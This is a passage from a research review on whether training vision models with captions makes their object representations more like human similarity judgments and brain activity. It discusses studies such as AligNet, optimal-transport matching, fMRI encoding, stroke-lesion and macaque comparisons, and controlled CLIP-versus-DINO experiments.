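The transformation multiplies each of a model's vectors x by a matrix W. To choose W, Muttenthaler and colleagues turned the model's similarities into probabilities. If S<sub>ij</sub> is the product (Wx<sub>i</sub>)·(Wx<sub>j</sub>), the probability that the model pairs objects i and j and leaves out k is

$$p = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

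They adjusted W to make the human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries. In the earlier example of the apple, banana and tennis ball, Model A's vectors have products of 8, 6 and 3, so without any transformation the model leaves out the tennis ball with a probability of 0.88. Model B makes the same choice with a probability close to zero. A matrix that divides the first number in each vector by three turns Model B's vectors into Model A's.

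A large improvement from the transformation therefore suggests that the model already had most of the relevant distinctions but weighted them wrongly. This could overstate what the model already had, because W is itself trained on human judgments. For a representation of 768 numbers, W has nearly 590,000 entries, which Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to roughly 433,000 choices. But the improvement held for objects not used in the fitting, and the same matrices improved agreement with two other data sets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

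In a 2023 follow-up, Muttenthaler and colleagues examined how the transformation affects the rest of the representation. The unrestricted version raised CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy at matching human choices on THINGS from 46.7% to 60.1%, but it disrupted fine distinctions, and only 12% of photographs kept the same nearest neighbor. Average accuracy at learning new categories from five examples each fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. They then added a penalty for changing which photographs were close together. The new transformation matched human choices almost as well (60.05%), preserved the nearest neighbor of 76% of photographs and raised the five-example accuracy to 69.9%.

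The model therefore seems to have placed similar items near each other but arranged them poorly overall. CLIP's loss gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.9 to its own caption and 0.2 to a caption about a truck, at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the second similarity to 0.1 changes the loss by less than 0.001, because the model already assigns almost no probability to the wrong caption. Training therefore rewards the model for separating dogs from trucks but has little effect on whether dogs end up closer to fish or to trucks, although people consider dogs and fish more alike because both are animals.

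So captions seem to give a model many of the concepts people use without making it arrange them as people do. The follow-up also suggests that models trained only on ImageNet may lack some of these concepts, since the gentler transformation did not consistently help these models with other tasks.

### AligNet and judgments at different levels

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a transformed model to retrain others, a method they call AligNet. They first transformed SigLIP, a model trained on captions much as CLIP is, raising its accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. They then ran the transformed SigLIP on 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs and trained other models to reproduce its probabilities.

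The changes followed human categories. In one ViT model, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, color or background, but after AligNet they were closer to other animals. Models trained by different methods also became more similar to one another.

The scores before this retraining are more informative for the question of language. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets showed three broadly different categories, some three members of one category, and some two members of one category and one of another.

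| Type of triplet | Agreement among people | Best score before AligNet | Model with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 57.4% | DINOv2, trained on images alone |
| Three members of one category | 65.9% | 62.9% | The original DINO, trained on images alone |
| Two members of one category, one of another | 89.2% | 93.7% | ViT-L, trained on ImageNet labels |

A model's score can exceed the agreement among people because its answer only has to match the majority. The ViT-L result is unsurprising, since the triplets in the last row use the same ImageNet categories that the model had learned to name. The other two rows are a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because the models closest to people had trained without words, even though the comparison included SigLIP and a model trained to write captions. This is strong evidence against the claim that human-like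 groupings require language, but weaker evidence against the claim that language helps, because DINOv2 and the caption-trained models learned from different images.

After AligNet training, all the models scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on image triplets drawn from three different categories. DINOv2's score no longer shows what a model can learn without language, because its improvement came from a caption-trained model and from human choices.

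### Matching objects without knowing which is which

In representational similarity analysis, a model can correlate well with human judgments just by separating animals from vehicles, even if it gets the similarities among animals wrong. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the object names from both the model's and the human table of distances, then tested whether the objects could be matched using the distances alone.

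Their method is called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. Let D<sub>ij</sub> be the human distance between objects i and j, and D′<sub>kl</sub> the model's distance between objects k and l. A table of weights Γ describes a matching, where Γ<sub>ik</sub> is how much of human object i goes to model object k. Every object has the same total weight. The method looks for the matching that minimizes

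$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

This sum is small when objects that are close together in people's similarity judgments are matched to objects that are close together in the model, and distant objects are matched to distant ones.

Suppose a person's distances are 0.1 between the apple and the banana, 0.4 between the apple and the tennis ball, and 0.7 between the banana and the tennis ball. For the same pairs, subtracting each model's similarities from 1 gives distances of 0.11, 0.33 and 0.67 for Model A and 0.09, 0.06 and 0.27 for Model B. Three objects can be matched one to one in six ways. The table gives the total squared difference for three of these matchings, counting each pair of objects once.

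| Matching | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every object matched to itself | 0.006 | 0.297 |
| Banana and tennis ball swapped | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| Apple and banana swapped | 0.206 | 0.422 |

For each model, the other three matchings are worse than the best one. The method identifies all three objects correctly for Model A. For Model B, it identifies the apple but mistakes the banana for the tennis ball, so its matching rate is one third.

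There are too many ways to match 1,854 objects to try them all, so Takahashi and colleagues ran 500 searches from random starting points for each of 27 models, some of them untrained, and kept the result with the smallest sum for each model. Random matching would identify about one object correctly.

The ordinary correlations differed little by type of training, at about 0.4 for models trained on labels and for SimCLR, and about 0.5 for CLIP models. The differences were much clearer in the matching test. Three CLIP models identified around 20% of the objects, and one of these reached 26.2%, or about 486 objects. Some models trained on labels identified about 10%. The image-only models did no better than chance, and one version of SimCLR identified none.

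The most useful comparison for isolating the effect of words is between versions of SimCLR, which Takahashi and colleagues tested before and after further training on ImageNet labels. The models performed at chance before this training, but two of the three versions identified about 10% of the objects after it. The models had the same design and the same source of images, so a larger or more varied collection of photographs cannot explain the improvement.

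CLIP's headline figure overstates how stable its results are. In the searches with the smallest sum, most of the other models trained on labels or captions were also close to chance. Takahashi and colleagues therefore also reported each model's search that identified the most objects. By this measure, most models trained on labels or captions reached about 10%, while the best image-only model reached 1.46%, or 27 objects, which they treat as chance. Picking a search this way requires knowing the right answers, so it shows that a good matching exists but not that the distances alone would lead to it.

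A model that fails to match individual objects may still have human-like categories. Takahashi and colleagues also counted a match as correct if it put an object in the right category out of 20 broad ones, such as animals, tools or furniture. The best CLIP models got about 50% right. In their most successful searches, SimCLR and SEER, another image-only model, got about 25% right, compared with about 15% by chance.

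The researchers then used an algorithm to group the objects in each model's representation and compared the groups with the categories people had assigned, correcting for chance agreement. By this measure, SimCLR and SEER did about as well as models trained on labels, but another image-only model, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, did poorly. Learning from images alone can therefore produce broad human-like groups, but only with some training methods.

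Takahashi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that fine-grained human-like representations depend critically on linguistic information. They compared distances without re-weighting, and in the fruit example, re-weighting one number would raise Model B's matching rate from one third to 100%. SimCLR's accuracy on THINGS rose from 47.3% to 56.4% after a linear transformation, so the model probably contains more of the human distinctions than a matching rate of zero implies.

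The choice of layer may also put image-only models at a disadvantage. Many of them train with a small extra network called a projection head, which researchers usually discard afterward. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) found that at least one layer of this head consistently matched THINGS judgments better than the final layer of the main network. The best-matching layers also tended to encode which objects appear together in photographs. These co-occurrences correlated with human similarity judgments at 0.374, so images contain some of the information that people use to group objects.

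### Training on eight broad classes

A model may need very little supervision to do well on these comparisons. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, sorted the ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes and trained new networks to tell only those classes apart. To make the classes, they found the three directions along which CLIP's representations of the photographs varied most and split the photographs in half along each, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes.

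A simple network trained on these eight classes correlated more strongly with the THINGS judgments than the same network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and this advantage held for 82% of the objects. The eight-class network also did better than every finished model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, a more recent relative of DINO. Even a network trained on coarse classes with only 10,000 photographs did better than one trained on 1,000 labels with about a million.

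CLIP learned from captions, so its eight classes could have passed on categories from language. Mehta and Bonner therefore tried other sources of classes. Classes based on the colors and brightness of pixels did not work well. Classes from DINOv3, which learned from images alone, produced trends similar to those from CLIP. So did handmade classes that combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The network trained on the handmade classes also did better than the one trained on 1,000 labels, though not quite as well as the one trained on CLIP's classes.

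These results weaken the case that detailed vocabulary produces high similarity scores. Training on the 1,000 ImageNet labels produced a less human-like arrangement than training on three yes-or-no distinctions, even though the labels contain far more human category names. This is probably because a network can learn to separate 1,000 classes without putting all the animals near one another, whereas the broad classes force it to organize objects at the level that random THINGS triplets test. The scores are correlations between tables of distances, so they don't show whether the eight-class networks would pass the stricter test that Takahashi and colleagues used. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that human vision also requires much finer distinctions than these classes can teach.

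### Differences that these comparisons leave uncontrolled

Finished models differ in many ways besides their exposure to language. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as SimCLR, and its images came from across the internet, while SimCLR's came from a collection built around 1,000 categories. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the training method from those of the network design and the images. Separating these effects requires training models on the same images with and without captions.

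Language may also have influenced the human judgments. THINGS participants didn't have to name anything, but they already knew words for the objects, and the Levels study accepted only fluent English speakers. Someone who silently thinks "musical instrument" may pair a drum with a violin for that reason. A model trained on English captions could then match people partly because English influenced both, while an image-only model could score lower because it lacks a category that people learned through language. The finding that language supervision can make models more like English-speaking adults still holds, but the poor scores of image-only models are weak evidence about whether human-like concepts in general require language.

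*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites evidence from the 1970s that people's similarity judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric, so that A seems more like B than B seems like A. For the models in these comparisons, the distance between any two photographs is fixed and the same in both directions. Some of the remaining disagreement with people may come from this way of measuring similarity rather than from the concepts the models have learned.

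## Comparisons of vision models with brain recordings and brain lesions

Researchers can also compare a model with the brain activity of people looking at the same pictures. Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures each voxel's response to each picture. The studies concentrate on the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that people need to recognize objects.

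Several studies have found that CLIP matches recorded brain activity better than models trained only on images, but the advantage shrinks or disappears when both kinds of model learn from the same images.

### Scoring a model against the brain

The most common method is the encoding model. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, found it in 22 of the 25 recent fMRI studies of language models that they reviewed. For each voxel, researchers look for weights w that turn the model's representation x<sub>i</sub> of picture i into a good prediction of the voxel's response y<sub>i</sub>. They usually choose the weights that minimize

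$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda |w|^2$$

where the second term discourages large weights, which tend to fit noise. They then predict the responses to pictures left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, averaged over voxels.

RSA fits no weights, so its results can differ from those of encoding models. In the fruit example, regression can undo the difference between Models A and B, so both would get nearly the same encoding score, but their RSA scores could be far apart.

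Researchers can also ask whether one model captures something that another misses. Let r<sub>BC</sub> be the correlation between the brain's distances and CLIP's, r<sub>BM</sub> the correlation between the brain's and MoCo's, and r<sub>CM</sub> the correlation between the two models'. CLIP's partial correlation with the brain, controlling for MoCo, is

$$\frac{r_{BC} - r_{BM}\,r_{CM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BM}^2)(1-r_{CM}^2)}}$$

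If these correlations are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.12, so CLIP captures something that MoCo doesn't, even though MoCo is the better match overall.

### Three models with increasing exposure to language

*Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used partial correlations to compare three networks with the same ResNet-50 design. MoCo learned from images alone, a standard classifier learned from ImageNet labels, and CLIP learned from captions. The final version appeared as *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (2025), and the figures below come from it unless otherwise noted.

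They first compared the models with human similarity judgments. In one set, 100 people rated pairs of 95 objects, in another 35 people rated pairs of 14 fruits and vegetables, and the third was THINGS. The average correlation with people was lowest for MoCo, higher for the classifier and highest for CLIP. The pairs that only CLIP considered similar tended to be related in meaning, while those that only MoCo considered similar tended to look alike. (Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS gave a less tidy ordering.)

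They then looked for places in the ventral visual cortex where CLIP's distances matched the brain's after controlling for both other models, and for places where the classifier's distances matched the brain's after controlling for MoCo.

| Participants | Pictures and task | CLIP adds to the other two | Classifier adds to MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hearing adults | Name 95 objects aloud | Yes | Yes |
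| 32 adults deaf from birth or early life | Name the same objects in sign language | Yes | Yes |
| 33 hearing adults | Judge whether 14 fruits and vegetables are normally red | Yes | No |
| 3 hearing adults | View 720 THINGS objects and watch for artificial images | Yes | Yes |

CLIP's contribution was about the same in deaf and hearing people (Hedges' g = −0.17, P = 0.51), so it doesn't seem to depend on experience with spoken language. It was stronger in the left hemisphere, where most people's language network is, in the first three groups (Cohen's d = 0.52, 0.90 and 0.83).

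The evidence from the left hemisphere is weaker than it first appeared. On a scale from −1 (entirely right) to 1 (entirely left), the three THINGS participants' scores were 0.45 to 0.60 in the preprint but are −0.17 to −0.38 in the final version. The preprint's abstract also claimed that CLIP "outperformed" the other models, but the final abstract claims only that it captured unique variance. The final claim is more accurate, because a positive partial correlation doesn't show that CLIP is the best match overall.

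### Stroke patients with damaged connections

CLIP might match the brain for reasons unrelated to language, because the captions it was trained on also carry information about how objects go together, such as hammers and hands, which people could learn by watching. Chen and colleagues reasoned that if the match comes from language, damage to the connections between the language system and the visual cortex should weaken the match.

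Thirty-three stroke patients without major damage to the ventral visual cortex did the fruit and vegetable task at least three months after their strokes. They were correct 90% of the time, compared with 92% for healthy participants. A scan that tracks the movement of water along nerve fibers measured how intact the connections were between the left ventral visual cortex and six language regions.

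One of the six showed a significant relationship. It led to the left angular gyrus, a region toward the back of the brain that helps combine information from language and the senses. After controlling for the total size of the damage, Chen and colleagues obtained

$$\text{integrity} = 0.379\,\text{CLIP} + 0.326\,\text{classifier} - 0.582\,\text{MoCo}$$

where each model's name stands for how well it matched the patient's visual cortex, and all quantities are in standard deviations. Patients with more damage to this connection had visual cortex activity that was less like CLIP (P = 0.030) and more like MoCo (P = 0.004). The classifier's coefficient was not significant (P = 0.080). The whole equation, including lesion size, explained 33% of the variation in integrity. When Chen and colleagues isolated what was specific to each model, integrity had a correlation of 0.41 with CLIP's match and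 −0.51 with MoCo's. The corresponding correlations for the connection to the right angular gyrus were −0.12 and 0.12, neither of them significant.

The variation between patients is the study's best evidence that language is responsible. CLIP's larger training set could explain why it matches brains well in general, but not why the same model matches some patients better than others.

The result is still tentative. Chen and colleagues tested six connections without correcting for the number of tests, and the equation's P value of 0.020 is above the 0.0083 threshold that a standard correction would set. A separate search across the whole brain did include a correction and also identified the area near the left angular gyrus. But strokes don't damage connections at random, and patients with damage there may differ in other ways.

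The task was also narrow. It covered only fourteen fruits and vegetables, which give 91 pairwise distances, and included no animals, tools or vehicles. The participants saw gray pictures and had to remember the colors, while the models received color versions. The connection might therefore matter more for recalling colors than for grouping objects. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* describes what appear to be the same 33 patients. There, damage to a different connection, from a language region in the anterior temporal lobe, affected both the visual cortex's representation of typical colors and the patients' knowledge of them.

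Captions influence CLIP's image network only during training, and afterward it can process a photograph without any text. If the lesion effect is real, the human visual cortex works differently. Chen and colleagues suggest that the adult visual cortex either communicates with the language system while a person looks at something or reorganizes after losing the connection. Either way, some of the resemblance between CLIP and people would depend on continuing input from the brain's language system.

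### Models trained on the same images

Wang and colleagues (2023) had already found that CLIP predicted activity in high-level visual cortex better than models trained without captions, but OpenAI's version of CLIP had learned from far more images than the usual comparison models. As Chen and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues also compared a CLIP-style model with an image-only model trained on the same collection, YFCC15M. In this comparison, CLIP's advantage shrank and remained mainly in two areas that respond strongly to bodies and faces.

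Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, found that training with language did not make models better at predicting activity in the ventral visual cortex when the network design and images were the same. It did make them much better at predicting how people rated the feelings that pictures evoked. Captions may therefore bring a model closer to human judgments without bringing it closer to the visual cortex.

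In a larger comparison that Conwell and colleagues published in 2024, language supervision again added little. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, summarize its main finding as the importance of a varied "visual diet", meaning the images a model learns from. The content of the images may matter more than their number. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes a large study in which training on a larger version of ImageNet did not significantly improve the match with the brain, but models trained on pictures of objects matched it much better than models trained only on places or faces.

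Chen and colleagues ran a similar check with CLIP and SimCLR models both trained on YFCC15M. CLIP still explained some brain activity that SimCLR did not in the THINGS participants and the group that judged fruits and vegetables, but not in either group that named objects. The effect was no longer stronger in the left hemisphere. Among the patients, the match specific to CLIP had a correlation of 0.34 with the integrity of the connection to the left angular gyrus and 0.18 with the integrity of the connection to the right. Only the first correlation was significant, but with 33 patients, the difference between the two is too small to show that the relationship is stronger on the left.

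Chen and colleagues note that the smaller training set weakened CLIP. This version identified ImageNet photographs with 40.4% accuracy without further training, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's version. Captions might improve a model's match with the brain only when it trains on very many of them. Testing this would require an image-only model trained on a collection as large as OpenAI's.

Both sets of results could also be correct because of differences in scoring methods. A partial correlation can detect a small contribution from CLIP even if its total score is no higher than SimCLR's. Regression can hide a difference in how two models arrange the same information. Averaging over a large region can also hide a local advantage. If captions raised the score by 0.05 in a tenth of the voxels and had no effect elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.005.

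Captions may also have more influence outside the visual cortex. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* compared neural recordings with two networks, one trained with captions and one trained only on images, that were matched for design, size and training data. This and the paper's other comparisons identified a group of sites that connect vision and language, running from the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes to the frontal lobe.

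### Monkeys

Monkeys have no language, so they offer a different test. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) applied encoding models to fMRI scans of four people and electrode recordings from six macaques, who had all seen the same 1,000 photographs. The image-only models and those trained with captions processed the photographs, while models trained only on text processed human-written captions of the photographs.

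| Region | Image-only models | Models trained with captions | Text-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque high-level visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Training on captions did not help vision models predict responses in the high-level visual cortex of humans or macaques. The text-only models also predicted the macaques' responses well, and those that predicted human responses better tended to predict macaque responses better too (rank correlation 0.64). Conwell and colleagues conclude that language models predict the visual cortex because language reflects the structure of the visible world, not because it has reshaped human vision. Their conclusion fits the natural abstraction hypothesis.

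The argument is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that language influenced the brain, but it can't rule out a smaller influence that is unique to people. Conwell and colleagues found that 67% of the variation they could explain in the human responses was shared with the macaques. Another 18.4% was explained only by the best image-only model, and 14.6% only by the best text-only model. The main analysis of the macaque electrode recordings covered only the first 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, whereas fMRI is slow enough to include later signals from other parts of the brain. If language acts on human vision through these later signals, as one of Chen and colleagues' explanations implies, the human scans could include an effect that the macaque recordings lack.

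### Similar scores from very different models

More recent work has not settled the dispute, partly because brain scores do not distinguish models well. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos and uses no language, had the highest overall scores. CLIP and a model trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of scenes were also among the best. In most brain regions, several models scored too close to the best one to be distinguished from it.

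Höfling and colleagues then applied a stricter test. Each visual region of the brain is more similar to some regions than to others, and this pattern of similarities is stable from person to person. A model that truly resembles a region should reproduce its pattern, but every model reproduced it less well than another person's brain did. The V-JEPA models did poorly on this test in most regions, despite their earlier high scores.

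The scores may be similar partly because they depend on only a few broad properties of images. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data share a set of dimensions. When they reduced a network to fewer than ten of the most widely shared dimensions, its similarity to the brain changed little. A model could therefore score well while lacking many of the finer categories that people use.

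A model can even score well without processing the image. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, gave text-only language models written descriptions of 906 photographs. At best, these models predicted responses in brain areas selective for faces, bodies and places almost as well as vision models did. Descriptions therefore contain much of the information that these areas represent. But both kinds of model accounted for less than half of the explainable variation in the brain's similarity patterns.

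A model's fit to brain recordings is also an imperfect measure of its fit to human categories, because the visual cortex doesn't always group objects the way people do when asked what they are. For example, it tends to group a cow-shaped mug with animals, though people know it is a mug. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested how CLIP groups such objects. The distances between objects in CLIP matched a grouping with animals (correlation 0.36) about as well as a grouping with other objects (0.37). Training CLIP to match the visual cortex more closely on these objects would move the mug toward the cows and away from other mugs.

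## Training experiments that keep the images and change the captions

The strongest test of what captions contribute is to train two models on the same images, one with captions and one without, using the same network design and a similar amount of training. A difference between the models then can't be due to one having seen more images or more varied ones. Researchers can also keep the images and the training method the same and change only the captions, which tests the prediction that a model may ignore whatever its captions don't reflect.

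Most of these experiments measure how well a model recognizes named categories or helps answer questions about pictures. These measures provide less direct evidence about human-like concepts than similarity judgments do.

### Better and worse captions for the same photographs

In 2022, Santurkar and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR, using the same network design for images and the same random alterations of each image. When both used CLIP's usual alterations, which only resize and crop, CLIP's average accuracy fell by 10% and SimCLR's by 50%, so an experiment that used only those would have greatly exaggerated the value of captions. A few differences between the models remained. For example, CLIP needs a separate network to process text and has half as many wrong answers to reject in each batch.

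Each model's score is its average accuracy with linear probes trained on 12 collections of images, most of which cover categories such as aircraft, birds, food and pets. The first training set was COCO, which has about 120,000 photographs with five captions each. The caption writers were told to describe only the important parts of the picture and to avoid proper names. SimCLR scored 56.0%. CLIP scored 57.5% with one caption per photograph, and 61.3% with one of the five captions drawn at random each time a photograph was used.

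Captions from the web gave different results. Conceptual Captions contains web images whose captions had to mention at least one object that an image-recognition program detected. YFCC contains Flickr photographs with whatever titles their owners gave them. Santurkar and colleagues trained models on 100,000 images from each collection, then replaced the original captions with ones generated by BLIP, a captioning model.

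| Captions used in training | Accuracy with Conceptual Captions images | Accuracy with YFCC images |
|---|---|---|
| None (SimCLR) | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| One original caption per image | 53.1% | 34.7% |
| One BLIP caption per image | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Five BLIP captions per image | 57.8% | 58.8% |

On YFCC, replacing each photograph's title with one generated caption raised CLIP's accuracy by 20 points, with the photographs and training method unchanged. People seldom describe what is visible in the photographs they post, so training on the original titles did little to make CLIP represent the objects. The generated captions made much less difference on Conceptual Captions, probably because filtering had already removed the least descriptive text.

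A larger training set can compensate for poor captions. Captions lowered accuracy in sets of fewer than about 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions or 500,000 from YFCC, and raised it in larger sets. SimCLR improved only slightly with more images, and Santurkar and colleagues concluded that captions can be worth more than any number of images.

They also tested consistency by writing artificial captions that listed the objects in each COCO photograph. CLIP's accuracy was 59.2% when the captions named every object and always used the same word for it, higher than with one human caption per photograph. It fell to 57.7% when the captions left out some objects at random, and to 56.6% when they also switched between synonyms. But with five captions per photograph, accuracy was 61.3% for human captions and at most 59.3% for incomplete artificial ones. Human captions therefore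 contain useful information beyond the names of objects, though one caption per photograph conveys it poorly.

These results support the argument that captions influence which differences a model represents. They also mean that whether training with language brings a model closer to human object categories depends on whether the text describes the objects.

### Ten million images with and without captions

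Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same network design (ViT-B/16), for 20 passes through the data. DINO never received the captions. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the two models, and compares CLIP's lead over DINO with the lead the original CLIP had over the original DINO, when the two learned from very different amounts of data.

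| Test | Matched CLIP | Matched DINO | CLIP's lead when matched | CLIP's lead in the original versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 65.8% | 66.4% | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% | −2.0 | 6.5 |

The original CLIP's leads on ImageNet and flowers disappeared, so they probably came from its training data. Its lead on car models stayed about the same, and its lead on birds grew. Two silver sedans from different makers look much alike, so training on images alone does little to separate them, but captions on the web often include the make and model. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps with categories that are hard to tell apart by eye. The flower result doesn't fit this conclusion, perhaps because color and shape already separate many kinds of flower.

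The researchers then searched the training images for pairs with a high similarity score in one model (above 0.8) and a low score in the other (below 0.5). Pairs that scored high only in CLIP tended to show the same type of object or the same written text, even in different styles, while pairs that scored high only in DINO tended to share colors or a visual style. These are extreme examples, so they don't show how often the models' scores conflict.

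A small numerical check supports the same conclusion. For images that each showed a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP kept the characters further apart. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.478 and 0.497. Comparing similarities between models is risky, because one model may spread all its vectors more widely than the other. But within each model, the patterns were further apart than the characters, and this gap was much larger in DINO.

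Finally, Liu and colleagues connected each image model to a language model and tested the combination on 20 sets of questions about pictures. On questions about reading text, the combination answered 47.5% correctly with CLIP and 40.0% with DINO. The two scored within half a point of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. With a different language model, CLIP's lead in reading text shrank to 3.8 points, but it also led by 3.9 points on general questions. Changing the language supervision, by using SigLIP's loss or a pretrained language model to process the captions, did not improve the results.

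It isn't obvious that all this makes CLIP more human-like. Grouping pictures by object instead of color resembles human similarity judgments, but sensitivity to printed text doesn't. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so a model can match the two by reading. A model that places a sign reading "dog" near photographs of dogs has learned something about the word, but people don't consider the sign a kind of dog. Car models are human categories, but many people can't recognize them, so CLIP probably learned the vocabulary of sellers and enthusiasts from the captions.

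People have concepts of color and style too, so DINO's groupings are recognizable to them, but they give those features less weight when they judge what things are. DINO, which was trained without captions, did as well as CLIP on the broad range of objects in ImageNet. The experiment is therefore good evidence that captions strengthen distinctions people put into words, and evidence against the claim that models need captions to learn ordinary object categories. Liu and colleagues didn't compare either model with human similarity judgments, which would be the natural next test.

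### Image-only training on billions of images

Ten million images is a small training set by current standards. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINOv2 models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data. To test the models, they attached each one to the same language model, kept the image model fixed, and trained the rest of the system to answer questions from 16 benchmarks.

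CLIP improved little beyond 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and overtook it on average at 5 billion. CLIP stayed ahead for longer at reading text and charts, but an image-only model with 7 billion parameters caught up after training on 8 billion images, counting repeats.

The images themselves contain a lot of writing, such as labels, signs and diagrams. Fan and colleagues suspected that the image-only models were learning from it, so they used another AI model to select images containing text and trained DINOv2 only on those. The models in the table have 2 billion parameters, and each DINOv2 model was trained on 2 billion images, with images repeated when the selected set was smaller than that.

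| Training | Average over all benchmarks | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on all images with captions | 53.0% | 36.1% |
| DINOv2 on all images | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| DINOv2 on images containing text (50.3% of the total) | 53.4% | 33.2% |
| DINOv2 on charts, tables and documents (1.3% of the total) | 53.7% | 40.4% |

In the smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues, better performance at reading text was one of the clearest effects of captions. In this larger experiment, a model without captions read text better than CLIP after training on pictures that included millions of charts and documents. The experiment didn't include a CLIP model trained on the same pictures, so it doesn't show how much captions would have added. The title's "language-free" is also a little misleading, because the charts and documents contain a lot of human language as images of text.

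Santurkar and colleagues concluded that captions were worth any number of images. That was true of SimCLR with a modest network and up to 2 million images, but the larger DINOv2 models continued to benefit from more data. The variety of images also mattered. When Fan and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet instead, larger models did not give better answers.

Some of the caption advantage may remain at scale. CLIP can compare a picture with any English phrase as soon as its training ends, while an image-only model needs further training to do this. Captions also seem to make learning more efficient in smaller models. Fan and colleagues' main tests did not include car models and bird species, where captions had helped most, so it is unclear whether that advantage would also disappear.

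Question answering is also a poor way to detect a difference in how two models arrange objects. The language model and the small network that connects it to the image model both learn from examples, so they can compensate for an arrangement unlike a person's. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) shows how insensitive question-answering scores can be. It took image networks trained on captioned images for 2, 4, 8 or 13 passes, then gave them all the same training on text and images together. Longer training on captions raised ImageNet accuracy but did not improve question answering, and an image network that started from scratch did about as well.

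Before connecting the models, Fan and colleagues measured how closely the arrangement of images in their image-only models agreed with the arrangement of the matching captions in Llama, a language model. Agreement rose with more varied images, and rose most when the model saw more of them. This suggests that a model can learn some of the structure found in text from pictures alone, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But the pictures came from MetaCLIP, a collection built for language supervision, so language may have influenced which ones the models saw.

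### Whether captions make features easier to name

If captions pull a model toward concepts that have words, the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from CLIP should be easier to name than those from DINOv2. Some examples support this. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a CLIP feature that responds to the Brandenburg Gate, German national team uniforms and Oktoberfest, which have little in common visually. Another responds to Brazilian cities, flags and celebrations. The search found no comparable country features in DINOv2.

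*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extracted a shared set of features from several models and looked for features active mainly in one model. Features specific to DINOv2 concerned depth, perspective and geometry, such as corners or the top face of a box. Features specific to the caption-trained SigLIP often combined a thing with its printed symbol. For example, one responded to both musical instruments and written notes. This fits the contrast that Liu and colleagues found, including CLIP's sensitivity to writing.

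Systematic comparisons have not found a consistent advantage for caption-trained models. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs that people had labeled with 312 properties of birds or 80 kinds of everyday object. For each label, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched it, using the score

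$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P is the share of photographs activating the feature that have the label, and R is the share of photographs with the label that activate the feature. They also allowed combinations of up to three features, since a model might represent "striped belly" with one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

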